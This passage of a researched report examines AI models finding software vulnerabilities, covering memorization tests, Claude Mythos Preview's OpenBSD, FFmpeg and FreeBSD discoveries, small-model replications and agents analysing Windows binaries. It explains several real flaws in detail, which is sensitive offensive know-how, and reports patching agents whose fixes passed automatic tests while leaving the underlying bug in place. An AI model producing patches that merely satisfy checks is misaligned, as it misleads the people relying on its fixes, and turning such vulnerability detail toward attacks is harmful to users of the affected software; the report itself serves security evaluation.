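None of the differences is statistically significant, and for the Claude models the rates before and after the cutoff are almost identical. Both groups of researchers concluded that memorization has little effect on the results. Shi and colleagues add that the same has been reported for other security benchmarks.

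The GPT results are less reassuring, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both did about 40% worse on flaws from after the cutoff. GPT-4.1 succeeded on only eight of its 142 later flaws, so its true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 11%. That range is consistent with no drop at all or with a drop of more than half, so a test this small would miss a moderate amount of memorization.

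The design of each benchmark also makes recall harder to detect. The CyberGym comparison used level 1, where the prompt describes the flaw. A model that remembers a public report gains little from it if the prompt contains much the same information. Level 0 would be a better test of recall. At that level, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 5 of the 142 flaws disclosed after its cutoff, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. We would expect this result if memory played no part, but five successes are too few to be sure.

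CyberGym-E2E gave the agents no description of the recorded flaw, but the success rates in the table count any flaw they found and fixed. Under the $10 limit, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of the original tasks, but its patch also stopped the recorded flaw in only 7.6%. Shi and colleagues sorted the tasks by the date the recorded flaw became public, which doesn't show when, or whether, anybody had reported the others. Repeating the comparison for the recorded flaws alone would be a better test for memory.

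Newer flaws might also be harder or easier than older ones for reasons unrelated to training. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the lengths of the inputs known to trigger the flaws, since agents do worse when a long input is needed. The lengths were similar for flaws from before and after the cutoffs, so difficulty probably does not explain the results.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure only whether records of the tested flaws helped the model. A model with a May 2025 cutoff was trained on the same thirty years of exploit writeups whether the flaw it examines was disclosed in April or June, so equal success on both cannot show whether those writeups helped.

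### Renamed variables and PrimeVul

Another way to disrupt memory is to change how the code looks without changing what it does. Here is the sixteen-byte buffer again with every name replaced.

```c
void f(const char *a, size_t b)
{
    char c[16];

    if (b > 64)
        return;

    memcpy(c, a, b);
}
```

After the names are changed, a length of 64 still overruns the buffer by 48 bytes. A reader who found the flaw from the sizes will find it again, while one who had learned to distrust functions with names like `store_name` no longer has that clue. Changing the names in a known program also lets testers compare results on the same flaw at the same difficulty, which they can't do by relying on a training cutoff.

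Language models used to fail this kind of test often. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2024), Ullah and colleagues reported that renaming functions or variables could cause leading models of the time, including GPT-4, to answer wrongly in 26% of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17%. A model that had worked out the flaw should have given the same answer each time.

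However, names also help readers understand what the programmer intended. Human reviewers would slow down too if a variable called `remaining_bytes` became `b`. A lower score after renaming therefore shows that the model relied on the names, but not whether it used them to recall memorized code or to understand what the code does.

PrimeVul, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues published in 2024, raised similar doubts. It contains about 7,000 vulnerable functions from real projects, and models must judge whether a single function is vulnerable. Earlier collections had many wrong labels, and copies of the same function appeared in both the training and test data. Ding and colleagues removed duplicates, checked the labels more carefully and tested models on code newer than their training examples. One model scored 68% on an older benchmark but 3% on PrimeVul, measured by F1, which is high only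 if a model catches most flaws and raises few false alarms.

The hardest part of PrimeVul paired each vulnerable function with its patched version. The two often differ by only a line or two, so a model that judges by general appearance gives both the same answer. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. This was good evidence that models of the time were matching surface patterns, such as the presence of a risky library call, without checking whether the code made that call safe.

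The question itself may have caused part of the failure. Risse, Liu and Böhme argued in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025) that whether a function is vulnerable nearly always depends on code outside it, as it does for the sixteen-byte buffer. A careful reader given only the function could not tell whether it was vulnerable.

The models and the tests have changed since then. An agent in CyberGym can read the callers, run the program and try again after a failed attempt. It must also produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one, a stricter form of PrimeVul's paired test, so it cannot pass by calling every risky-looking function vulnerable. The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore contradict the broad claim that language models can only match surface patterns in code. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from letting them run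 the program, though Project Zero's experiments with Naptime suggest that the tools account for a good deal of it.

The patches that models wrote still showed signs of shallow understanding. Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents the planted flaws from DARPA's final and inputs that triggered them. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Many of these patches stopped the crash without correcting its cause, for instance by adding an arbitrary limit to a loop instead of fixing the error that made it run forever. Those agents used models from 2025, but Shi and colleagues still found a small share of such patches in their 2026 benchmark. These added a check at the point of the crash and left the original mistake in place.

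## OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD, 2026: old flaws missed by earlier reviewers

In most of the searches described so far, people gave the model a clue, such as a recent code change or the name of a flaw class. Anthropic gave no such clues when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model searched whole projects and found flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD that were 27, 16 and 17 years old, respectively. OpenBSD and FreeBSD are operating systems used on servers and network equipment. FFmpeg is a library that most large video services use to read and write video files.

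### A one-paragraph request

The researchers put each project and its source code in an isolated container with no internet access. They ran Claude Code there with Mythos Preview as its model and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. The agent could read the code, form a theory, run the program, add debugging code and try again. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

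The researchers asked each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. Agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list. A final agent then judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out minor problems that would affect hardly anyone.

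People chose the starting point in the SQLite search, but here the model did much of the choosing. Old writeups might help most with that choice, but the rule behind those examples of a 1 and a 5 takes only a sentence or two to state. The ranking also matters less when there is enough money to search nearly every important file, because a file with a mediocre score still gets searched. Writeups may also have influenced which lines an agent treated as suspicious within a file. Carlini and colleagues describe what the searches found but not the reasoning in each run, so readers can't check this.

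People still chose the projects and built the test environments. They also concentrated on memory corruption, partly because a sanitizer can confirm it. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), reports an email in which Nicholas Carlini said he took his Linux scaffold, set up a FreeBSD environment and replaced "Linux" with "FreeBSD". The post argues that a person also chose to point the scaffold at the faulty component, but nothing in the email, as the post reports it, supports that. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model spent several hours scanning hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel.

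### OpenBSD: a number that is both too low and too high

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. With selective acknowledgement (SACK), which OpenBSD added in 1998, the receiver can also report data that arrived after a gap, so the sender resends only the missing part. The sender keeps a list of holes, the ranges it has sent but the receiver has not yet acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14.

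When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the acknowledged block covers. If the block starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, the code adds a hole for the new gap to the end of the list. Before doing any of this, it checks that the end of the block is within the range of data in transit, but it doesn't check the start. That omission is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

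The kernel crashes if one block deletes the only hole in the list and also makes the code add a new one. The code attaches a new hole to the last one in the list, but the list is now empty, so it writes through a null pointer. It looks impossible for one block to do both, because it would have to start at or before the hole's start to delete the hole, but after the highest acknowledged byte, which comes after the hole, to add a new one.

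The way OpenBSD compares TCP sequence numbers makes this possible. The numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to 0 after 4,294,967,295, so a small number can come after a large one. OpenBSD therefore subtracts the second number from the first and reads the result as a signed number. A negative result means that the first number comes earlier. This works as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, which is half the full range, and genuine sequence numbers always are.

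The problem is easier to see with 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. As signed numbers, 0 to 7 keep their values and 8 to 15 become −8 to −1. The method handles wrapping over short distances. For example, 1 − 15 is −14, which wraps round to 2, so 1 comes two places after 15. Suppose the only hole starts at 1, the highest acknowledged byte is 3, and a new block has a stated start of 10.

| Question | Subtraction | Result as a signed 4-bit number | Answer |
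|---|---|---|---|
| Does the block start before the hole? | 10 − 1 = 9 | −7 | Yes |
| Does it start after the highest acknowledged byte? | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 | Yes |

Because both answers are yes, the code deletes the hole and then tries to add another. Only 9 and 10 of the sixteen possible starting numbers have this effect. With 32-bit numbers the proportion is normally far smaller, so a fuzzer choosing numbers at random would be very unlikely to find one.

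A reader can derive all of this from the rules of C, the TCP standard and one part of the kernel. The derivation is much longer than for the sixteen-byte buffer and involves two mistakes that are harmless separately. Check Point Research had already studied this code. Its article *TCP SACK security issue in OpenBSD* describes a different flaw, CVE-2019-8460, and explains how the list of holes works. Even if Mythos Preview had learned the data structure from that article, it would still have had to work out the new flaw.

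OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March, explaining that packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel. According to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the fix took three lines and the project labelled it a reliability fix. The article questions whether the flaw was as dramatic as the headlines suggested. An attacker could crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, which is serious for a firewall, but could not use the flaw to read data or run code. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical flaw the model found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

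### FFmpeg: slice 65,535

H.264, one of the most common video formats, divides a frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes uses pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to. Each entry is an unsigned 16-bit number, which can range from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with −1 to mean "no slice", and each −1 is stored as 65,535.

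The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Normal video has only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535, the value that marks a position as having no owner. But if a frame has enough slices for one to be numbered 65,535, FFmpeg treats that slice as the owner of every position still marked "no owner", including positions outside the picture. FFmpeg then acts as if a block at the edge has a neighbour that doesn't exist, and writes outside the memory it should use.

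The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added H.264, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the vulnerability critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place and would be hard to exploit. They stress that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. A likely reason is that the same lines run for slice 5 and slice 65,535, so adding slices does not increase the coverage that guides a fuzzer. Guiding fuzzers by coverage failed in the same way with the SQLite flaw.

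SQLite's 2024 flaw also involved −1 as a special value, and its 2025 flaw involved a number cut from 32 bits to 16. Google's account of the 2024 flaw had been public for more than a year, so Mythos Preview may have learned from it to distrust such special values. It could equally have learned this from the many C programs that use −1 in the same way, and it could have derived the collision from the sizes of the two numbers alone.

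### FreeBSD: 96 bytes of room and a limit of 400

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, closely resembles the sixteen-byte buffer example. It is in the code that authenticates clients of the NFS file server, which lets computers use files stored on another machine. One function copies part of an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer whose first 32 bytes hold a header, leaving room for 96 bytes. The only length check allows up to 400 bytes, so a message can overrun the buffer by up to 304 bytes.

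Johnston (2026) gives the same cause in *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies FreeBSD's fix, and adds a check that the copy will fit. The advisory from FreeBSD (2026), dated 26 March, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Sources differ on whether an attacker had to log in to exploit the flaw. Johnston says this was not necessary, as do Carlini and colleagues. FreeBSD says in the advisory that a client could trigger the overflow without authenticating, but that running code in the kernel takes an "authenticated user".

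Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) had already described almost the same mistake in MIT's version of the Kerberos login system. A function with a very similar name copied the same field into a buffer without checking that it would fit, and the only limit on the field's length was again 400 bytes. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) places that flaw in a library for RPCSEC_GSS, the protocol that the faulty FreeBSD code implements. According to the blog flyingpenguin, both programs descend from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the code a year later without the fix. The blog concludes that Mythos Preview's discovery was "just retrieval".

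The history is a good reason for doubt, but it does not prove that the model recalled the 2007 advisory. A model trained on a large part of the public web has probably seen the advisory, though flyingpenguin offers no evidence that Mythos Preview saw or used it. Even if the model recalled the advisory, it would have had to check that FreeBSD's function lacked the same test. It also did not need the advisory, because anyone reading the function can see that 400 is more than 96.

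The older flaw undermines Carlini and colleagues' claim that when a model finds a zero-day, they can be certain it did not do so because the flaw was in its training data. That is true of the exact flaw, but here the training data may have included a description of the same mistake in a closely related program. The FreeBSD discovery is therefore weaker evidence than the OpenBSD one that the model found the flaw by reasoning from the code.

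The 2007 advisory also shows that a writeup achieves little if nobody acts on it. In the more than eighteen years it was public, no one reported the same mistake in FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues think the main lesson is about scale, since a model can search even the files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

### Costs, reviews and patches

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These totals do not show how often the model finds a particular flaw, because Anthropic's agents focused on different files, whereas Heelan gave o3 the same code a hundred times.

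By April, Anthropic said it had found thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure agreement on severity, not how many reports were false. Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

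Later figures from Anthropic are a better guide to accuracy, although they cover all its Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Most of o3's reports on ksmbd were false, but o3 could not run code, whereas Anthropic's agents tested their theories before reporting them. The 94% includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the developers are unlikely to fix.

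| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to developers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to developers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Total reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

So developers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found. Outsiders can now examine more of the work, because the findings have 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, though some are not yet public. Most of the published CVE records concern memory corruption. Others describe an SQL injection in the publishing software Ghost, a way to forge certificates in the encryption library wolfSSL, and another login flaw in Rocket.Chat.

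In the April post, Carlini and colleagues described a memory error in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The monitor was written in a language that normally prevents such errors, but part of the code bypassed the protection. Anthropic now lists a similar error in Firecracker, a monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. The descriptions match, so it may be the same flaw, but the match doesn't prove it.

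### AISLE's test with small models

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that small, cheap models could recover much of Anthropic's analysis. He isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, explained that it handled login data from the network, and asked eight models without tools to assess it for vulnerabilities.

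All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, costs $0.11 per million tokens. Most calculated that the buffer had 96 bytes of room, as Anthropic had. DeepSeek R1 counted two more header fields and got 88, which Fort thinks is closer to the real layout.

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Chase Brower reported on X that GPT-OSS-20b still found a flaw when he gave it the patched function. Fort called this a very fair test and ran most of the models three times on both the vulnerable and patched versions. The table also includes his grades for the OpenBSD flaw, for which he again gave the models the relevant code.

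| Model | Found the flaw in the old FreeBSD code | Recognized the patched code as safe | Grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

These six models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code. Their usual argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length is unsigned and can't be negative. GPT-4 failed PrimeVul's paired test in a similar way in 2024. The models had done the arithmetic correctly on the old code, so they were not simply guessing. But most of them also seem to have reacted to how risky the copy looked, and they gave a false reason once the patch had removed the real one.

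Larger models made the same kind of mistake in Fort's third test. A short Java program puts a constant, the user's input and another constant in a list. It then removes the first item and uses the new second item in an SQL query. That item is the other constant, so the user's input never reaches the database. Most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic reported an SQL injection anyway, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tracked the list's contents incorrectly. Several cheaper models got it right, as did OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

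Critics replied that the small models had much more help than Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post, says AISLE told them which code to examine, what vulnerability to look for and which flaw classes to consider. Fort had himself acknowledged that his prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when numbers wrap round, which is the central idea in the OpenBSD flaw. He therefore treats his results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve without help. He also argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search to the right code anyway. Flyingpenguin reports an email in which Carlini objected that the FreeBSD case was meant to show that Mythos Preview could write an exploit, an ability that AISLE's detection test did not address.

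AISLE then tried to remove the models' biggest advantage, which was being told where to look. Its *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner that runs small models over a whole codebase without that help. AISLE says the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with the smallest model, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's developers have confirmed. The new bugs are stronger evidence because AISLE already knew about the old one when it built the scanner, but they don't show how many false alarms somebody had to reject.

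The security firm Vidoc tried to reproduce the harder OpenBSD find with models that anyone could buy. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in three out of three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs Anthropic showcased*. Opus 4.6 was in use by early February 2026, before OpenBSD released its patch, so it can't have learned of the flaw from the patch or from Anthropic's announcement. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) claims that commercial models and an open-source workflow replicated such finds, and credits the software that manages the models as well as the models themselves.

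So the ability to recognize these flaws, when given the right few hundred lines of code, is fairly common among models. Another forum post, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, expresses more surprise that human researchers missed the flaws than that AI models found them. Mythos Preview found them from a general request and checked its suspicions by running the code, which is harder than any of Fort's tests. But the dispute is about model size and the software around the models, and it doesn't address the effect of security writeups, which all the models had presumably learned from.

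### "We did not explicitly train"

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which include writing exploits and analysing programs without source code. They believe these abilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer can't prevent these abilities just by leaving hacking exercises out of training, because any model good enough at programming will acquire them.

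The OpenBSD flaw fits this explanation. Finding it takes careful reasoning about ordinary code, and the same skill would help a programmer fix the code that manages the list of holes or write it correctly to begin with. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275.

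That comparison shows a large improvement but not what caused it. Anthropic could have changed many things between the models, and Carlini and colleagues do not describe how their training differed. The word "explicitly" also allows for training that helped indirectly. For example, training on software repair would probably include fixing some security flaws, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help the model patch flaws also help it exploit them.

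The statement is about what Anthropic set out to teach the model. It does not imply that writeups, advisories or exploit code were missing from the pretraining text, and other parts of the same post suggest they were there. In their conclusion, Carlini and colleagues list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons language models are now so effective. They also report in a footnote that when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, including CVE-2024-1086, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. They give this as one reason for testing the model on zero-days instead.

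Mythos Preview had therefore learned from at least some exploit writeups and could recall them when a task matched. Finding the three old flaws didn't require a writeup, although the 2007 Kerberos advisory came close to describing one of them. If Opus 4.6 had learned from much the same writeups, they can't explain why Mythos Preview found more than twice as many crashes, though they could still have contributed to both models' results.

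## Finding flaws in programs without source code

Most of the systems described so far read source code. Much commercial software, including most of Windows, reaches users only as a binary, the compiled form that a processor runs. A flaw in the source is normally still in the binary, because the binary carries out the same steps, but compiling removes many of the clues that help a reader notice it.

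### What the compiler throws away

Here is the sixteen-byte buffer again, with a call to another function, `save`, in place of the comment.

```c
void store_name(const char *data, size_t len)
{
    char name[16];

    if (len > 64)
        return;

    memcpy(name, data, len);
    save(name);
}
```

A compiler turns this code into numbers that stand for processor instructions. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, the comparison with 64 becomes the four bytes 48 83 FE 40. A disassembler prints such bytes as readable instructions. The listing below, with explanations added on the right, is typical of optimized code.

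```
      cmp   rsi, 64     ; compare the length with 64
      ja    done        ; leave if it is greater
      sub   rsp, 24     ; reserve 24 bytes on the stack
      mov   rdx, rsi    ; how much to copy
      mov   rsi, rdi    ; where to copy from
      mov   rdi, rsp    ; where to copy to
      call  memcpy
      mov   rdi, rsp
      call  0x401170
      add   rsp, 24     ; release the 24 bytes
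done: ret
```

Decompilation goes one step further and reconstructs readable source code from the binary. A decompiler might produce this:

```c
void sub_401130(void *a1, unsigned __int64 a2)
{
    char v3[24];

    if (a2 <= 64) {
        memcpy(v3, a1, a2);
        sub_401170(v3);
    }
}
```

The flaw is still visible, since up to 64 bytes go into a smaller buffer. But the buffer now seems to hold 24 bytes, because the compiler reserved 16 for the name and 8 more to keep the stack aligned, and these instructions don't record where the name ends. Someone reading the decompiled code would calculate a maximum overrun of 40 bytes instead of 48.

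| In the source | In the binary | How an analyst can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The name `store_name` | An address | Work out the purpose from the callers |
| `data` points to text | `data` points to something | See how other functions use it |
| A buffer of 16 bytes | 24 reserved bytes | See how much of the buffer `save` reads, which may not settle it |
| An unsigned length | `ja`, a jump used for unsigned comparisons | Read it from the instruction |
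| The limit of 64 | 64 | Read it from the instruction |
| Comments | Nothing | Guess from the context |

The name `memcpy` is still visible because this program uses the function from a shared library, where it has to be looked up by name. Developers can also leave their own function names in a binary to help with debugging, but a stripped binary has none of these. Larger programs lose more of their structure when compiled. A named field in a record becomes a distance from the record's start, and a call to a C++ method may become a jump through a table of addresses.

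Decompilation is therefore a harder version of the renaming test, because it removes the names and also makes some sizes and types uncertain.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge and symbolic execution

Automated systems were finding flaws in compiled programs before language models could read code. In August 2016, seven such systems competed without human help in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The organizers gave them specially written programs in compiled form only. Each system had to find flaws, exploit them in its opponents' copies, and patch its own copies without breaking them or slowing them down too much.

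A system proved a flaw existed by controlling where the program went next or by reading from a protected area of memory. These rules gave the systems an exact definition of success, much as a sanitizer does for a fuzzer.

The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. The programs in the contest it won were also simpler than real software. They ran on an artificial operating system that offered only seven services, while Linux offers hundreds, so the teams could model every service a program might use.

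Mayhem and several of its rivals relied on symbolic execution. This method runs a program with symbols in place of actual input and records the conditions that lead to each path. For the sixteen-byte buffer, let the length be L. One path requires L > 64 and returns at once. The other requires L ≤ 64 and reaches the copy. The tool then asks a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, whether the copy can go beyond the reserved space:

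L ≤ 64 and L > 24

Any length from 25 to 64 satisfies both conditions, so the tool has derived the overflow from the binary without trying each length. A solver could handle the arithmetic behind the OpenBSD flaw in a similar way.

Reaching the flawed code is difficult because each independent branch can double the number of paths through a program. Thirty branches can produce over a billion paths, and loops add more. Fuzzers get through ordinary code quickly but have trouble with exact checks. If a program continues only when four bytes match a particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A solver can calculate the required value from the condition.

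Driller, a system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, combined the two methods. It ran a fuzzer until the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, used symbolic execution to find an input that passed the check blocking it, and gave that input to the fuzzer. Stephens and colleagues (2016) tested Driller on 126 programs from the contest's qualifying round. It crashed 77, compared with 68 for the fuzzer alone and 16 for symbolic execution alone.

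Like ordinary fuzzers, these tools used no exploit writeups. Their results show that a machine can find some flaws from compiled code alone, at least in small programs.

### The objection of 2024

After Big Sleep found its first SQLite vulnerability, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative told IT Brew that the result was impressive, with the big caveat that Google's system had the whole program's source code. Childs said "you can't do that" with a closed commercial product such as Windows or Adobe Reader, so he expected language models to be most useful to developers before release.

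Childs was right about Big Sleep, but his objection applies only to outsiders, because the company that makes a closed product has its source code. A Microsoft team that includes several former members of Team Atlanta has since built an AI system to search the company's proprietary code. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had itself found a greater share of that month's patched flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI. It added that most of the additional flaws AI was finding in well-studied code belonged to familiar categories.

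Anthropic's April 2026 post on Mythos Preview also answered the objection for outsiders. Carlini and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure in which the model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. The researchers then give an agent both the reconstruction and the original binary, and ask it to find vulnerabilities and to "validate against the original binary where appropriate". They run the agent repeatedly, as they did on open-source projects.

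The second stage matters because a plausible reconstruction can be wrong. In the sixteen-byte buffer example, a model that sees a limit of 64 might write `char name[64]`, since a careful programmer would have made the buffer size match the limit. The reconstructed code would then no longer contain the flaw. The opposite mistake would create a flaw that the real program doesn't have.

Earlier research suggests that both good guesses and mistakes are common. DIRTY (Chen and colleagues, 2022), a system trained on decompiled public C code, predicted the programmer's variable names 66% of the time and the correct types 76% of the time. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reconstructed functions would compile and pass the original functions' tests. One of its models succeeded on about 68% of functions compiled without optimization, but on fewer than 40% of those compiled with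 it.

Those were much smaller models than Mythos Preview, working on short functions, so we can infer little from the numbers about what current models can do. Passing tests is also a weak measure for security work. If the tests for `store_name` use only short names, versions with 16 and 64 bytes will both pass.

### Which of the closed-source claims have been confirmed

Carlini and colleagues say this procedure found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Their examples are attacks that could remotely crash servers, flaws in firmware (the software built into a device) that let them take full control of smartphones, and chains of flaws that give an ordinary user full control of a desktop computer. As of April, none of these flaws had been both patched and made public, so the post does not give their root causes.

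Instead, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of two documents, one concerning a lock-screen bypass on a smartphone and the other a remote attack that crashes an operating system. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to produce a different file later that gives the same number. They promised to release such documents once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to the company affected. Neither had been released by mid-July 2026. The hashes can prove that the documents existed when the hashes were published, but not that the flaws described in them are real.

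Several later fixes credit Anthropic or its researchers, but none clearly confirms one of these claims:

- In May 2026, Apple credited Calif and Anthropic with finding a kernel flaw that it fixed in macOS 26.5, according to MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026). Apple publishes much of its kernel's source.
- In June, it credited Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, working "with Claude", for a use-after-free in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, as reported in Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early* (2026). WebKit is open source.
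- Apple later credited the same two researchers and Claude with a Safari flaw, CVE-2026-64757, according to Notebookcheck. The credit doesn't say whether they worked from source code or a binary.

Anthropic's public record of disclosed flaws covers only open-source projects, so the April claims about closed software, including those about firmware, still rest on Anthropic's word.

A separate Anthropic test used 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. According to an account quoted in Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day*, the models identified the flaws by patch diffing, which compares the code before and after a fix, and then wrote exploits for them. The Stack reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 21. Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled code, so this is evidence that the model can work with binaries,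 though the comparison showed it where to look, as patch diffing always does.

### Agents on Windows binaries

The best-documented answer to Childs comes from a university group and concerns Windows, one of the products he named. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent that combines a language model with a decompiler and a debugger. The group used it to find 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and 8 in kernel drivers, and reported them all to Microsoft. Twenty-three received CVE numbers, and the bounties totaled $203,000. The payments are better evidence than a hash because they suggest that somebody outside the project checked at least some of the flaws.

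They also compared several tools on 20 objects that use COM, the system through which Windows programs call one another's functions. A COM object often runs in a high-privilege service but accepts requests from low-privilege programs, so memory corruption in the object can give an ordinary user control of the service.

| Tool | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| SLYP | 64 |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | 61 |
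| Claude Code | 49 |
| Best conventional analyser, without a language model | 35 at most |

Lee and colleagues designed both SLYP and the comparison, and a score of 64 out of 64 doesn't rule out flaws that every tool missed. Still, two general-purpose agents found most of the flaws without SLYP's special tools.

One of the paper's examples, CVE-2024-49095, shows what an agent has to reconstruct. The flaw is in a Windows printing service function that replaces a stored print ticket. The fragment below is simplified from the decompiled code.

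```c
old = *((_QWORD *)this + 10);
if (old)
    free(old);
buf = allocate(*((unsigned int *)this + 22));
*((_QWORD *)this + 10) = buf;
memcpy(buf, a3, *((unsigned int *)this + 22));
```

The two numbered positions would have been named fields in the source code. The first starts 10 × 8 = 80 bytes into the object, and the second starts at 22 × 4 = 88 bytes, immediately after the first. The code frees and replaces whatever the first field points to, and uses the second as a size. An analyst can infer that the first is a pointer to the ticket and the second is the ticket's length.

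The function works correctly if each call finishes before the next begins. But if two calls overlap, both can read the same old pointer and free it twice. One call can also store a new buffer that the other frees before the first has copied the ticket into it, which is a use-after-free. The logoff flaw in ksmbd also depended on two requests overlapping.

The agent can't tell from the function alone that calls can overlap. That depends on a COM setting, stored in the Windows registry, that controls whether an object handles one call at a time or several at once. This service allows several. SLYP's tools can look up the setting, and its prompt gives general rules about locks and object lifetimes.

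The function also kept its real name, `SetPrintTicket`. Microsoft publishes the names of many Windows functions to help people debug their programs, so these binaries can be easier to read than fully stripped ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system for stripped binaries. It uses conventional analysis to trace how data flows through the program, limits the model to flows supported by evidence, and then runs the program to confirm each suspected flaw.

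Confirming flaws was much harder for the general-purpose agents than finding them. SLYP produced a crash that a debugger could verify in 67.5% of cases, while Codex and Claude Code with their default tools produced none. (67.5% of 64 functions is not a whole number, so the cases must be a different set or include repeated attempts.) The general-purpose agents became competitive when Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's specialized tools.

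### The line in Claude Opus 5's safeguards

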